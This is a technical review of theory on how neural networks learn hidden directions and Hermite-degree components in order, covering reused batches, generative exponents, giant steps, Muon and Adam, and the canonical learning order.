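Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, extend this line of work to deep networks by replacing the slow escape from saddles with a direct computation. Consider a layer that receives the representation z(x) from the layer below it and has very small weights. Expanding the gradient for one neuron's weights w gives, to leading order, a change of

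η(c₀·û + c₁·Ĉw),

where û is the average of y·z(x), Ĉ is the average of y·z(x)z(x)ᵀ over the training data, and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that depend on the neuron's start. The first term pushes towards the best linear feature. The second makes each eigenvector of the matrix Ĉ grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

For Gaussian inputs, enough data and the target 3He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂), the matrix Ĉ has eigenvalues of 4.24 along z₁, 1.41 along z₂ and zero in all other directions. Gradient descent from tiny weights would amplify z₁ at three times the rate of z₂, as a linear network does with two modes of strength 3 and 1. A single eigendecomposition finds both directions at once, and the eigenvalues give the order in which gradient descent would have learned them.

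Neural low-degree filtering does this for each layer, without backpropagation. It computes û and the eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, keeps only these directions, and passes them through a random nonlinear layer. The output becomes the representation for the next layer, where the procedure repeats. A linear or logistic model at the end makes the predictions.

Depth helps because a quadratic function of the second layer's input can be a quartic function of the original input. Dandi and colleagues study a target that computes √d hidden variables quadratic in x, then one variable quadratic in those, and finally applies a tanh. A fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to beat a trivial guess, while filtering layer by layer needs about d^2.5. For d = 100, that is 100 million examples versus 100,000. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error dropped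 near the predicted number of examples.

They also derived a rule that a feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images, with animals and vehicles as the two classes, by comparing the eigenvectors from smaller samples with those from 60,000 images. The agreement rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. The procedure matched or beat gradient descent early in training and when data were scarce, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps.

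Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the same task and measured how closely its features matched those from the filtering procedure. The match improved in clean steps when they trained one layer at a time, with each layer improving during its own turn, but these steps disappeared when they trained all layers together, as people normally do.

The derivation relies on strong assumptions. Gradient descent trains the layers one after another, each layer's weights start much smaller than those of the layer before it, and the activation has three bounded derivatives and is zero at zero, which excludes ReLU. The theorem also covers only a short period, in which the weights change by no more than about their starting size. The authors hypothesize that the eigenvectors can also describe later training.

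The method also uses no information beyond second order. For the target He₃(z₁) with Gaussian inputs, both û and Ĉ average to zero in the first layer, so the method finds nothing there. Dandi and colleagues note that higher-degree targets would require tensors in place of matrices, and that finding the leading directions of a tensor can be much harder. A single eigendecomposition of the raw inputs therefore can't handle targets with a leap of three or more, which cause the longest plateaus under online SGD.

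## Changing the training procedure: reused batches and other optimisers, from 2024

The waiting times in the staircase theory hold for online SGD with small steps, on the squared loss or on the correlation loss 1 − y·f(x), where y is the label. For a neuron with output weight one in a network whose output is still close to zero, one step on the example (x, y) changes the neuron's weights w by ηyσ′(w·x)x, where η is the step size. The label enters this update only as the factor y, and the example is independent of w because it is new. If w has almost no overlap with the hidden direction u, the average movement along u is the average of σ′(w·x) times the average of y·z, with z = u·x. When the target has no degree-one component, this product is zero, and learning is delayed until the neuron's tiny overlap grows. Since 2024, several groups have shown that other training procedures shorten this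 waiting time, often to about d examples.

### Two steps on one example

Suppose that the neuron starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same example. The first step gives w = ησ′(0)yx. The neuron's weighted sum on this example is now ησ′(0)y‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is close to d for Gaussian inputs. With η = c/d, the sum is about cσ′(0)y, which doesn't shrink as d grows. The second step then adds η·T(y)·x, where

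T(y) = yσ′(cσ′(0)y) = σ′(0)y + cσ′(0)σ″(0)y² + ½c²σ′(0)²σ‴(0)y³ + …

So the second step equals an ordinary step in which T(y) replaces the label, although the loss has not changed.

For the target y = He₃(z), the average of y·z is zero. The square y² has a degree-two coefficient of 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, and the cube y³ has a degree-one coefficient of 9√6 ≈ 22. Squaring the label lowers the information exponent from three to two, and cubing the label lowers the exponent to one. A label between −0.82 and 0.82 can come from three different values of z, while a label of 3 can only come from z ≈ 2.45. The contributions of large and small labels cancel exactly in the average of y·z. Cubing gives the large labels more weight, so they no longer cancel.

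A ReLU neuron transforms the label by becoming inactive on some examples. Suppose it starts with random weights of length one and has output weight −1. On an active example, the first step lowers the weighted sum by cy, so many examples with large positive labels become inactive and don't contribute to a second step on the same batch. For He₃ and c = 1, the average push towards u in that second step is about 0.04, whereas with new examples it is zero.

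Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call this effect hidden progress. After one step on a batch, the weights may be no more aligned with u, but they now include a multiple of every example in the batch. On the second pass, each example's weighted sum therefore depends on its own label. The other examples add random noise of about the same size, which is too small to hide this dependence.

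They proved that two steps on one batch of size proportional to d find every direction along which some polynomial of the label has a linear component. The proof keeps the output weights fixed and assumes a smooth activation whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero. In simulations, they trained a single ReLU neuron on He₃ with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples per batch. The neuron clearly overlapped with u after two steps on one fixed batch, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch, despite using more data. Neither version found the direction of He₄ within a few steps. He₄ is symmetric about zero, so every function of its label is also symmetric and has no linear component.

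These results disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data can lower the number of examples needed only to about d^(Leap/2), which is about 350,000 for He₃ and d = 5,000.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, analysed a version that processes one example at a time. It takes a trial step of size about 1/d, computes the gradient for the same example at the trial point, and applies this gradient to the original weights. For any polynomial link function, they proved that the neuron reaches a sizeable overlap after about d examples if the polynomial is not even, and about d(ln d)² if it is. They expect, but did not prove, the same effect in ordinary training over several epochs. Many other examples then come between two uses of the same one, but they are nearly uncorrelated with it, so they should barely disturb the information about its label stored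 in the weights.

### The same network with fresh and with reused data

The clearest side-by-side test is in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024), which compares online SGD in batches of eight with 16,384 gradient steps on a single fixed batch. Both procedures trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on He₃(u·x), using the squared loss and a step size of 1/d, for dimensions d between 100 and 1,000.

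With the fixed batch, the test error became small once the number of examples exceeded a multiple of d, within a range of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With online SGD, Lee and colleagues used roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, but the test error did not drop, and the average squared overlap between the neurons and u stayed below about 0.1. The information exponent does not fully explain this failure, because ReLU has a degree-three component only when the neuron's bias is nonzero. The fixed batch reduced the number of examples needed, but not the computation, since training used each example 16,384 times.

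The theorem in this paper needs only two uses of each example. It covers polynomial activations with random coefficients and a procedure that trains the hidden layer before the output layer, with an added interpolation step that moves the weights back towards their previous values. The proof uses the fact that, for every polynomial link function, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most two, or one if the polynomial is not even. The number of examples is then d times a power of ln d, with a constant that grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

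Lee and colleagues compare this with the rates for other methods, including smoothed SGD, which averages the loss over nearby weights before taking the gradient. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | He₃ | He₃, d = 1,000 | He₄ | He₄, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, each example used twice | d | 1,000 | d | 1,000 |
| Smoothed online SGD | d^1.5 | 32,000 | d² | 1,000,000 |
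| Online SGD | d² | 1,000,000 | d³ | 10⁹ |
| Kernel method | d³ | 10⁹ | d⁴ | 10¹² |

### Targets that stay hard

If training can transform the label, the information exponent of the original label no longer measures the difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any function of the label can have. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of Heₖ(z) over examples with label y is nonzero for some values of y. It is never larger than the information exponent. It is one for every odd Hermite polynomial and two for every even one, so it doesn't grow with degree.

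The generative exponent can also be finite when the information exponent is infinite. For example, if y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every z, so the squared loss gives no signal. The average of y² given z is z², so the generative exponent is two.

For some functions, no transformation of the label lowers the information exponent to two or less. One example is y = z²·exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is four. Each label between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above. The two corresponding values of z² − 1, weighted by how often each occurs, cancel exactly for every such label. The label therefore carries no information of degree two, and because the function is symmetric about zero, it carries none of degree one or three.

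For a generative exponent k* of at least two, Damian and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms, which work with noisy averages of any function of x and y, need about d^(k*/2) examples. Converting the noise level into a number of examples relies on a standard heuristic. They also gave an efficient algorithm that succeeds with this many. For k* = 4 and d = 1,000, that is about a million examples, while a brute-force search would need only some multiple of a thousand. They constructed smooth link functions with every generative exponent. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), strong label noise can open large gaps between efficient algorithms and brute-force search even when the generative exponent is at most two.

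If a label y can only be +1 or −1, every function of it has the form a + by, so transforming the label cannot reveal anything new. This is why a product of three ±1 inputs, the standard leap-three target, stays hard with reused data.

### Staircases with reused data

Reusing data removes some stages but not others. Arnaboldi and colleagues tested targets with several Gaussian directions. The table gives the number of steps the network takes to find each direction, omitting constants and extra logarithms.

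| Target | Online SGD | Each example used twice |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + He₃(z₂) | z₁ after d, z₂ after d² | both after d |
| z₁z₂z₃ | all after d² | all after d ln d |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | d² | more than d ln d |
| He₂(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃) | z₁ after d ln d, then z₂ and z₃ after d ln d more | the same |
| He₄(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃) | d² | z₁ after d ln d, then z₂ and z₃ after d ln d more |

On the first target, the long plateau before the network learns z₂ disappears, because the network now finds both directions in about d steps. On He₂(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃), the staircase remains. The target sign(z₁z₂z₃) alone has a two-valued label and stays hard to learn, but once the network has found z₁, the other two directions become easier to find.

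The lowest-degree component of the last target has degree three and comes from the sign term, and online SGD has to use it to find all three directions at once. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that with reused examples, the network instead learns z₁ first from the degree-four term, then the other two directions from the sign term. This staircase does not exist for online SGD. The order in which a network finds directions therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the target, and the degree of a term in the original label can be a poor guide to that order.

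### How large the first step must be

Reusing an example helps only if the first step is large enough for the label to change the neuron's weighted sum noticeably. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, worked out how the number of examples needed depends on the step size. They also introduced alternating SGD, which updates a neuron's output weight before its hidden weights. If the output weight starts at one, the first update changes it to 1 + ηyσ(w·x). A single update of the hidden weights then includes a term proportional to ηy² as well as one proportional to y.

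For He₃, this method needs about

min(d², d/η²)

examples, leaving out logarithms. The two terms are equal at η = d^(−1/2), which is 0.032 for d = 1,000. Below this rate, the method needs a million examples, like online SGD. It needs about 100,000 at η = 0.1, and about a thousand at η = 1. A simulation with d = 50 showed the same shape. The number of examples stayed constant up to a critical rate and then fell in proportion to 1/η².

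This result is relevant to an open disagreement about gradient flow on a fixed dataset, which reuses every example continuously but takes infinitely small steps. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues expect gradient flow to find new directions in the same way as their two large steps. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best proven guarantees for gradient flow on the squared loss still depend on the information exponent, and suggest that the step size is the reason.

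Online SGD itself has not become faster. Many proofs rescale the weights to length one after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that plain SGD without this rescaling still needs about d^(k−1) steps when the information exponent k is at least two, so the rescaling does not cause the slowness.

### Other losses and other inputs

A different loss can transform the label without reusing batches. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) studied how many noisy gradients of a chosen loss an algorithm needs to find the relevant inputs of a sparse function. For the squared loss, the number is the same as for correlational queries, so the leap still applies. For some other losses, including the absolute error |y − f(x)|, these algorithms do as well as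 algorithms that can use any function of the label.

The gradient of the absolute error contains the sign of y − f(x), which is the sign of y while the network's output is near zero. For He₃, the average of sign(y)·z is about −0.44, so online SGD with this loss has a degree-one signal from the start, and its neurons can line up with u or −u after about d examples. The long plateau of He₃ therefore depends on the squared loss as well as on the target.

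The input distribution also matters. If each input zᵢ is +1 or −1 with nonzero mean m, the product z₁z₂z₃ contains the linear terms m²(zᵢ − m). *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that random biases of this kind give most sparse functions a leap of one. The signal can still be weak, since each linear coefficient is only 0.01 when m = 0.1.

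### Giant first steps

Large steps on large fresh batches also change when a network learns each direction. In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) analysed one gradient step on the hidden weights with a learning rate proportional to the number of neurons. A batch of about d examples is necessary and sufficient to align the neurons with the target, but only along a single direction. Learning several directions in one step takes at least about d² examples, and a direction whose lowest component has degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ.

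For He₃, one giant step uses about d³ examples, whereas online SGD uses about d². But a computer can process the whole batch in parallel, while online SGD must take its steps one after another.

Several giant gradient steps, each on a new batch of about d examples, learn a staircase target one direction per step. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ takes three steps. The order is the same as with small steps, but each giant step moves the weights substantially along the new direction, so a single update replaces the long plateau near a saddle. If the target has no linear component along a direction, even given the directions already found, no fixed number of such steps can learn that direction.

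Dandi and colleagues also compared a network after one giant step with a random-feature model. When the target was z₁ + z₁z₂, the step lowered the test error substantially. The network had learned only z₁ from the step, but z₁z₂ is linear in z₂ once the features depend on z₁, so fitting the output weights captured that term too. When the target was z₁ + z₂z₃, the step didn't help, because knowing z₁ gives no information about z₂z₃.

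### Muon and Adam

Common optimisers also rescale the gradient, which can remove the cause of the ordering in linear networks. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions but all singular values equal to one. In the two-mode linear network with strengths 3 and 1, the two weights p and q of each mode then grow at the same constant speed. Starting near zero, each mode has strength t² at time t until it reaches its target. The weak mode finishes at t = 1 and the strong mode at t = √3 ≈ 1.73, whereas under gradient flow the strong mode finishes first. The loss has no plateau under Muon.

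This calculation uses exact gradients. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that Muon does lose the sequential order with exact gradients, and that small batches restore it. A one-dimensional analogue, which steps by the sign of the gradient, shows why. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 both have sign +1 and cause equal steps. If small batches add Gaussian noise of standard deviation one, the average signs are about 0.08 and 0.24, so the larger gradient moves the weights about three times as fast. The effect persists for heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance.

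Learning in this order does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that SGD generalises better than Muon on tasks where the dominant features are the ones that matter, but that the better optimiser depends on the task.

Adam rescales each weight separately. If each mode had its own weights, the calculation for Muon would apply to Adam too, but in ordinary networks the modes share weights. Rahaman and colleagues trained with Adam and without batch noise, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues also used Adam for their transformers. Adam's rescaling did not remove the learning order in either case.

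## Learning a function's components in order of degree, 2023 to 2026

The staircase theory concerns the search for hidden directions. This search is short when the target is single-index with a linear part, but the network must still fit the link function after it finds the direction. It could fit the whole curve at once, or fit its average, then its slope, then its curvature. The leap is the same in both cases, and in Abbe and colleagues' theorem the fitting happens in a separate final phase.

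Three papers analyze how a network fits the target when both layers learn together. Berthier and colleagues proposed a time at which the network learns each degree of a target with a single hidden direction. In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) proved these times for degrees zero and one, and found that the argument for degree two omits something essential. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for targets with many hidden directions, the network learns the components in order of degree.

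### Two numbers per neuron

Berthier and colleagues use the same setting as the opening section's loss formula, with a single-index target and a wide network that has no biases and whose hidden weight vectors have length one. Both layers follow gradient flow, but the output weights learn 1/ε times as fast as the hidden weights, and the theory concerns small ε.

A network of this kind with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons has 100,100 weights. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the loss depends only on the output weights aᵢ, the overlaps sᵢ = wᵢ·u and the inner products wᵢ·wⱼ, much as in Saad and Solla's analysis. That leaves 5,150 numbers. In a wide network the inner products drop out as well. The parts of two weight vectors that are perpendicular to u point in nearly independent random directions, and in high dimension such directions are almost orthogonal, so wᵢ·wⱼ is close to sᵢsⱼ. Now 200 numbers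 describe the network, and the input dimension no longer appears in their equations:

ε · daᵢ/dt = Σₖ σₖ sᵢᵏ eₖ

dsᵢ/dt = aᵢ(1 − sᵢ²) Σₖ kσₖ sᵢ^(k−1) eₖ

Here eₖ, the bracketed term for degree k in the loss formula, is φₖ minus σₖ times the average of a·sᵏ over the neurons. It measures what the network has not yet fitted at that degree.

Networks can learn a target's components in order of degree because the degree-k term's effect on an output weight contains a factor of sᵏ, where s is the overlap of that neuron's hidden weights with the target direction. In high dimension, random hidden weights start with overlaps near zero, so at first only the degree-zero term acts on the output weights and only the degree-one term acts on the overlaps. Higher-degree terms start to matter as the overlaps grow. If the target had no degree-one term, the overlaps would stay at zero in the high-dimensional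 limit.

### The canonical learning order

The network learns the degree-zero component in a time of about ε. The average output weight ā obeys ε·dā/dt = σ₀(φ₀ − σ₀ā), so its distance from φ₀/σ₀ shrinks like e^(−σ₀²t/ε). The overlaps hardly change in that time.

After that, differences between neurons start to grow. Write α for the amount by which a neuron's output weight exceeds the average. While the degree-one part is still missing, α and s drive each other:

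ε · dα/dt = σ₁φ₁s  and  ds/dt = σ₁φ₁α.

If α starts at α₀ and s at zero, then α = α₀cosh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε) and s = √ε·α₀sinh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε). The average of a·s therefore grows like √ε·e^(2|σ₁φ₁|t/√ε), and it reaches ordinary size at

t = √ε · ln(1/ε) / (4|σ₁φ₁|).

When σ₁φ₁ is positive, neurons with above-average output weights turn towards u and the others turn away from it. The two groups' contributions to degree zero cancel, so the average stays correct, while their contributions to degree one add up. The linear part rises along the same logistic curve as a mode in a linear network. The mechanism amplifies differences between output weights, so they must be unequal at the start. By the end, the output weights are of order ε^(−1/4) and the overlaps of order ε^(1/4), or about 32 and 0.03 for ε = 0.000001.

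For a higher degree l, suppose the network has just fitted degree l − 1. The average of a·s^(l−1) is then of order 1, whatever ε is. The push of degree l on an overlap is lσₗφₗ·a·s^(l−1), so the overlaps grow at a speed that does not depend on ε either. Berthier and colleagues expect the overlaps to be about ε^(1/(2l)) at this point. At that speed, the overlaps change by a substantial fraction in a time of about ε^(1/(2l)), which is the predicted time for degree l. The drop in the loss should take a shorter time, about ε^(1/(l+1)).

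Berthier and colleagues call this schedule the canonical learning order. It holds up to level L if, as dimension and width go to infinity and then ε goes to zero, the loss plateaus after the network learns each degree up to L, at half the sum of φₖ² over the degrees not yet learned. For the link function in the opening section's worked example, the plateaus are at 0.72 and 0.22. The output weights and overlaps still grow during these plateaus, so the network moves along a surface of nearly constant loss rather than staying near a single saddle.

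The schedule is better supported for some degrees than for others. Berthier and colleagues proved that the reduced equations describe large networks. For degrees zero and one, they solved these equations by matched asymptotic expansions, which find an approximate solution on each time scale and join the solutions where the scales overlap. This method is standard in applied mathematics, but it is not a proof.

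For higher degrees, Berthier and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified model. Its activation has only the degree-l component, and its weights start at the sizes expected at the end of the previous stage. The model learns its component at a time of order ε^(1/(2l)) if enough neurons have favourable signs. If hardly any do, the overlaps can shrink to zero, and the model never learns the component. They conjecture that the full network behaves like the simplified model for suitable activations, targets and starting weights. They also found that learning no longer follows the order of degree when some coefficients are zero.

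### Why higher degrees blur together

The table gives the predicted times for σ₁ = ½ and |φ₁| = 1. The theory does not determine the constants for the other degrees, and the table sets them to one.

| Degree | Time | ε = 0.001 | Length of the drop | ε = 0.000001 | Length of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | ½√ε ln(1/ε) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
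| 2 | ε^(1/4) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | ε^(1/6) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | ε^(1/8) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

At ε = 0.001, the network takes about a hundred times as long to learn degree one as degree zero, but only 1.6 times as long to learn degree two as degree one. The drops in loss for degrees two, three and four overlap, so the loss would fall in one long slope. At ε = 0.000001, the learning times for degrees one and two differ by a factor of 4.6, but those for degrees three and four differ by a factor of only 1.8.

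Learning degree l + 1 takes ε^(−1/(2l(l+1))) times as long as learning degree l. A tenfold difference between degrees two and three therefore requires ε = 10⁻¹², and the same difference between degrees three and four requires ε = 10⁻²⁴. A simple simulation needs steps of about size ε to follow the fast output weights, so separating degrees three and four this way would take around 10²¹ steps. In simulations, Berthier and colleagues saw components learned in order of degree only up to degree two, which they attribute to the closeness of the learning times and the computation needed for small ε. They also found that small networks often fail to learn every component.

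When both layers learn at the same speed, ε is 1 and all the predicted times have the same order of magnitude. The schedule therefore applies to a network whose output layer learns much faster than its hidden layer, and it does not predict separate steps under equal learning rates.

None of the times in this schedule depends on d. Berthier and colleagues proved that, as a consequence, if the canonical order holds, online SGD reaches any given small loss after a number of examples proportional to d, however many degrees it must learn. For a kernel method, the number of examples grows as a power of d that rises with the degree.

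However, the constant in front of d grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. The bound on the gap between a real network and the reduced equations also grows exponentially, because it contains the factor e^(MT(1+T)²/ε²), where T is the training time and M a constant. For ε = 0.001 and T = 0.11, when the network should be learning degree one, the exponent is about 135,000 times M. Gerbelot and Mourrat note that these bounds cover the whole schedule only if the width and the dimension grow exponentially with 1/ε. The bounds are probably loose, since ReLU networks with only 10 or 50 neurons followed the reduced equations closely in Berthier and colleagues' simulations.

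### Degrees zero and one, proved

Gerbelot and Mourrat work directly with the reduced equations for an infinitely wide network. They assume that all Hermite coefficients of the activation and the target are positive, that the starting output weights are bounded, and that all overlaps start at zero.

Under these assumptions, the average output weight comes within about ε^η of φ₀/σ₀ by a time close to ηε·ln(1/ε)/σ₀², for any η between 0 and 1. The network fits any fixed share of the linear component, such as 99%, by a time arbitrarily close to √ε·ln(1/ε)/(4σ₁φ₁) when ε is small. Berthier and colleagues had derived this same formula, including the factor of four.

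Gerbelot and Mourrat's simulations use the coefficients σ₀ = 0.4, σ₁ = 0.5, φ₀ = 1 and φ₁ = 2. With these coefficients, ε = 0.000001 and an average output weight that starts at zero, the average is within about 0.001 of its final value by time 0.00005. The network learns the linear part at about time 0.0035, some 70 times later.

The proof compares the true path with an explicit one that keeps only the terms of degrees zero and one. On the explicit path, the deviation of each output weight from the average is its starting value times a growing number β, and the overlap is the same starting value times a number γ. The quantity β² − γ²/ε stays equal to one, just as p² − q² stays constant in a linear network. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that the true path stays inside a tube around the explicit one. The tube's radius grows with β, but the ratio of the radius to β shrinks as a power of ε. The true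 path therefore cannot reach the linear component much earlier or later than the explicit one.

### What goes wrong at degree two

Berthier and colleagues' simplified model treats each degree as if the network had already learned all the earlier ones. Gerbelot and Mourrat showed that it isn't safe to drop the errors at degrees zero and one, even when they are already tiny.

Suppose that the network has just learned the linear part and that ε = 0.000001. Leaving out constants, the output weights are then about 32 and the overlaps about 0.03. The remaining errors are at most about √ε = 0.001 at degree zero and ε^(1/4) = 0.03 at degree one. But the equation for the output weights divides every push by ε. The pushes on an output weight are therefore

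- from degree zero, up to 0.001/ε = 1,000
- from degree one, up to 0.03 · 0.03/ε = 1,000
- from degree two, about 0.03²/ε = 1,000

All three have the same order of magnitude, as do the pushes of degrees one and two on an overlap, which are both about 1. Making ε smaller does not help, because the three pushes grow at the same rate.

While the quadratic part grows, the components already learned act as constraints that hold the averages of a and a·s nearly fixed. For example, when σ₂φ₂ is positive, the degree-two term raises the output weight of every neuron. Unopposed, this would raise the average output weight above φ₀/σ₀, and the network would lose the constant it had learned. But any drift in the average slightly increases the degree-zero error, which pushes the average back with the large factor 1/ε.

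Gerbelot and Mourrat replaced the small errors with exact constraints, enforced by two time-varying coefficients. They proved that the true weights, rescaled to ordinary size, stay within about ε^(1/8) of the constrained system's solution. The result holds over any fixed length of time, measured in units of ε^(1/4), as long as the weights have not grown beyond a fixed multiple of their starting size. It applies to a version of the equations that drops all degrees above two and keeps the push from degree two constant, which is reasonable while the network has learned almost none of the quadratic part.

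They also simulated the constrained system, the simplified model and the equations they had proved the result for, with ε = 0.00001 and 0.000001. In the simplified model, the average of a·s², which measures progress on the quadratic part, began growing much too early. The constrained system stayed much closer to the equations, especially at the smaller ε. Even to see degrees one and two separate, they needed a smaller ε than the 0.001 and 0.0001 that had sufficed for degrees zero and one.

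The two accounts also differ in which neurons grow. In the simplified model, nearly every neuron whose output weight started above the average grows on the time scale ε^(1/4). In the constrained system, only a small fraction of neurons grow very large, and the others readjust so that the average and the linear part stay correct.

The prediction that the quadratic part begins to matter at times of order ε^(1/4) still holds after this correction. When the network finishes learning that part is unknown, because nobody has yet solved the constrained system or described its behaviour quantitatively. The predicted times for degree three and above are less certain, because they assume that the network finishes learning degree two with overlaps of about ε^(1/6) and output weights of about ε^(−1/3) across many neurons. If a few neurons account for most of the quadratic part, their weights must be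 larger than that, and the next stage starts from different conditions.

### Many directions and weights of ordinary size

Zhou and colleagues study a sum of r neurons whose directions are perpendicular to each other,

f\*(x) = σ(w₁\*·x) + … + σ(wᵣ\*·x),

with Gaussian inputs. The network that learns it has m neurons, and each contributes (1/m)·|wᵢ|²·σ(wᵢ·x/|wᵢ|), so the squared length of a neuron's weight vector plays the role of its output weight. All hidden weights learn at the same speed. The activation is even, meaning that σ(−z) = σ(z), so neither the target nor the network has components of odd degree.

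Many proofs of incremental learning start from tiny weights, which keep the neurons from influencing each other. Zhou and colleagues instead use what they call standard initialisation, where each weight vector starts with a length of about one, so the network's output influences every neuron from the beginning. "Standard" refers only to the length of the weights, since the network still has the mean-field factor of 1/m and its average output starts at 1/r of the target's.

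Their theorem gives three transitions. The table omits constants and logarithms from the times. It shows the loss for σ(z) = |z| and r = 20, assuming that the network learns each component completely before starting the next. The loss starts at about 118.

| Component | Time of transition | For r = 20 | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 0 | 1/r | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Degree 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
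| Degrees 4 and above | r | 20 | close to 0 |

The average matters so much because the r neurons in the target all have positive averages, which add up. The degree-zero part of the loss grows like r², while every other part grows like r. With r = 20, the first drop removes 97% of the loss, so the later steps would be hard to see on a linear plot.

Zhou and colleagues' theorem bounds the loss before and after each transition, so it proves a staircase in the loss, which Abbe and colleagues' theorem does not. But they treat all degrees from four upwards as a single stage.

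For this target, the directions the network can find depend on which components it fits. The degree-two part of f\* is an equally weighted sum of squares along r perpendicular directions. Rotating these directions within their span leaves the sum unchanged, so it determines the r-dimensional subspace but not the individual directions. The network needs the components of degree four or higher to identify those directions.

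### How mass moves between neurons

Zhou and colleagues track the mass, the average squared length of the weight vectors. While the network learns the degree-zero component, all neurons grow by nearly the same factor and keep their directions. The mass rises from about 1 to about r along a logistic curve. With σ(z) = |z| and r = 20, it passes 10 after about 0.06 units of time.

From then on, the total mass stays fixed because the network has already fitted the average, and any increase would make its average output too large. One part of the network can therefore grow only if another shrinks. Gerbelot and Mourrat's analysis has a similar constraint, although its networks and targets are different.

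Take d = 100 and r = 20. After the first stage, the mass of 20 is spread evenly over 100 input directions, and 16 units of it lie in directions that are irrelevant to the target. Let β₁ be the mass in each relevant direction and β₂ the mass in each irrelevant one. Both are 0.2 at this point, and for a perfect fit β₁ must be 1 and β₂ must be 0. Each obeys an equation that contains the same brake on the total mass, but β₁ also receives a push from degree two. Subtracting the two equations gives

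d/dt ln(β₂/β₁) = −4σ₂²(1 − β₁).

The irrelevant mass declines as long as β₁ is below 1. Ecologists model species that compete for the same resources with similar equations, called Lotka–Volterra equations.

The advantage of the relevant directions fades as β₁ approaches 1. With σ(z) = |z| and a total mass of exactly 20, β₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in about 1.7 units of time but takes about 8 more to reach 0.9. Zhou and colleagues avoid this slowdown with weight decay, which shrinks every weight at a rate proportional to its size. The decay keeps β₁ slightly below 1, so the relevant directions keep a small constant advantage and the irrelevant mass decays exponentially.

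After the second transition, nearly all mass is in the right subspace, but most neurons point somewhere between the r target directions. The terms of degree four and higher pull each neuron towards the closest target direction. Its squared alignment p with that direction grows at a rate of about p² while p is small. Among m random neurons, the best-aligned one starts at about p = 2 ln(m)/r, and the time it needs to align is proportional to 1/p, or r/ln m. This slow alignment produces the longest plateau. The loss hardly changes during it because the few neurons that are turning towards the target directions carry very little mass.

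Once these neurons have aligned, the competition repeats. The same limit on total mass holds back both the aligned neurons and the spread-out ones, but only the aligned ones grow by fitting the higher-degree components. Mass therefore shifts to the aligned neurons, and the loss drops for the last time. As in Gerbelot and Mourrat's account of degree two, a few neurons fit the new components while the others lose mass.

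### From the theorem to an actual training run

Zhou and colleagues trained a network with m = 250 neurons on a target with r = 20 directions in d = 100 dimensions, using plain gradient descent on n = 50,000 examples. The loss fell in the predicted order of Hermite degrees. The total mass settled quickly. The mass then shifted into the target subspace, and then gathered in the neurons aligned with the target directions.

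The proof covers a somewhat different procedure. Weight decay is on for most of training and off at the end. For a short interval after some neurons have found their directions, the procedure also multiplies the learning rate of neurons above a certain length by m. Zhou and colleagues needed this learning-rate change for technical reasons. It probably doesn't cause the stages, since the experiment with plain gradient descent went through the same ones, but there is still no proof without it.

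The activation must be |z| or a smooth even function whose even-degree Hermite coefficients are all nonzero. ReLU qualifies only if the neurons start in pairs with opposite weights, because each pair then computes a function of the form |z|.

The theorem also needs at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples. For d = 100, this means at least a million neurons, compared with 250 in the experiment. These requirements come from the method of proof, and Zhou and colleagues do not consider them optimal. The required width is still far smaller than the exponentially large widths in Berthier and colleagues' bounds.

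Zhou and colleagues get the improvement by comparing the finite network with a symmetrised copy of itself rather than with an infinitely wide network. They make the copy by averaging the network over all sign changes of the inputs and all reorderings of the irrelevant inputs, none of which affect the target. The network's loss then exactly equals the copy's loss plus the squared distance between the network and the copy. The copy's equations are simple enough to analyse, and the authors prove that the distance stays small throughout training.

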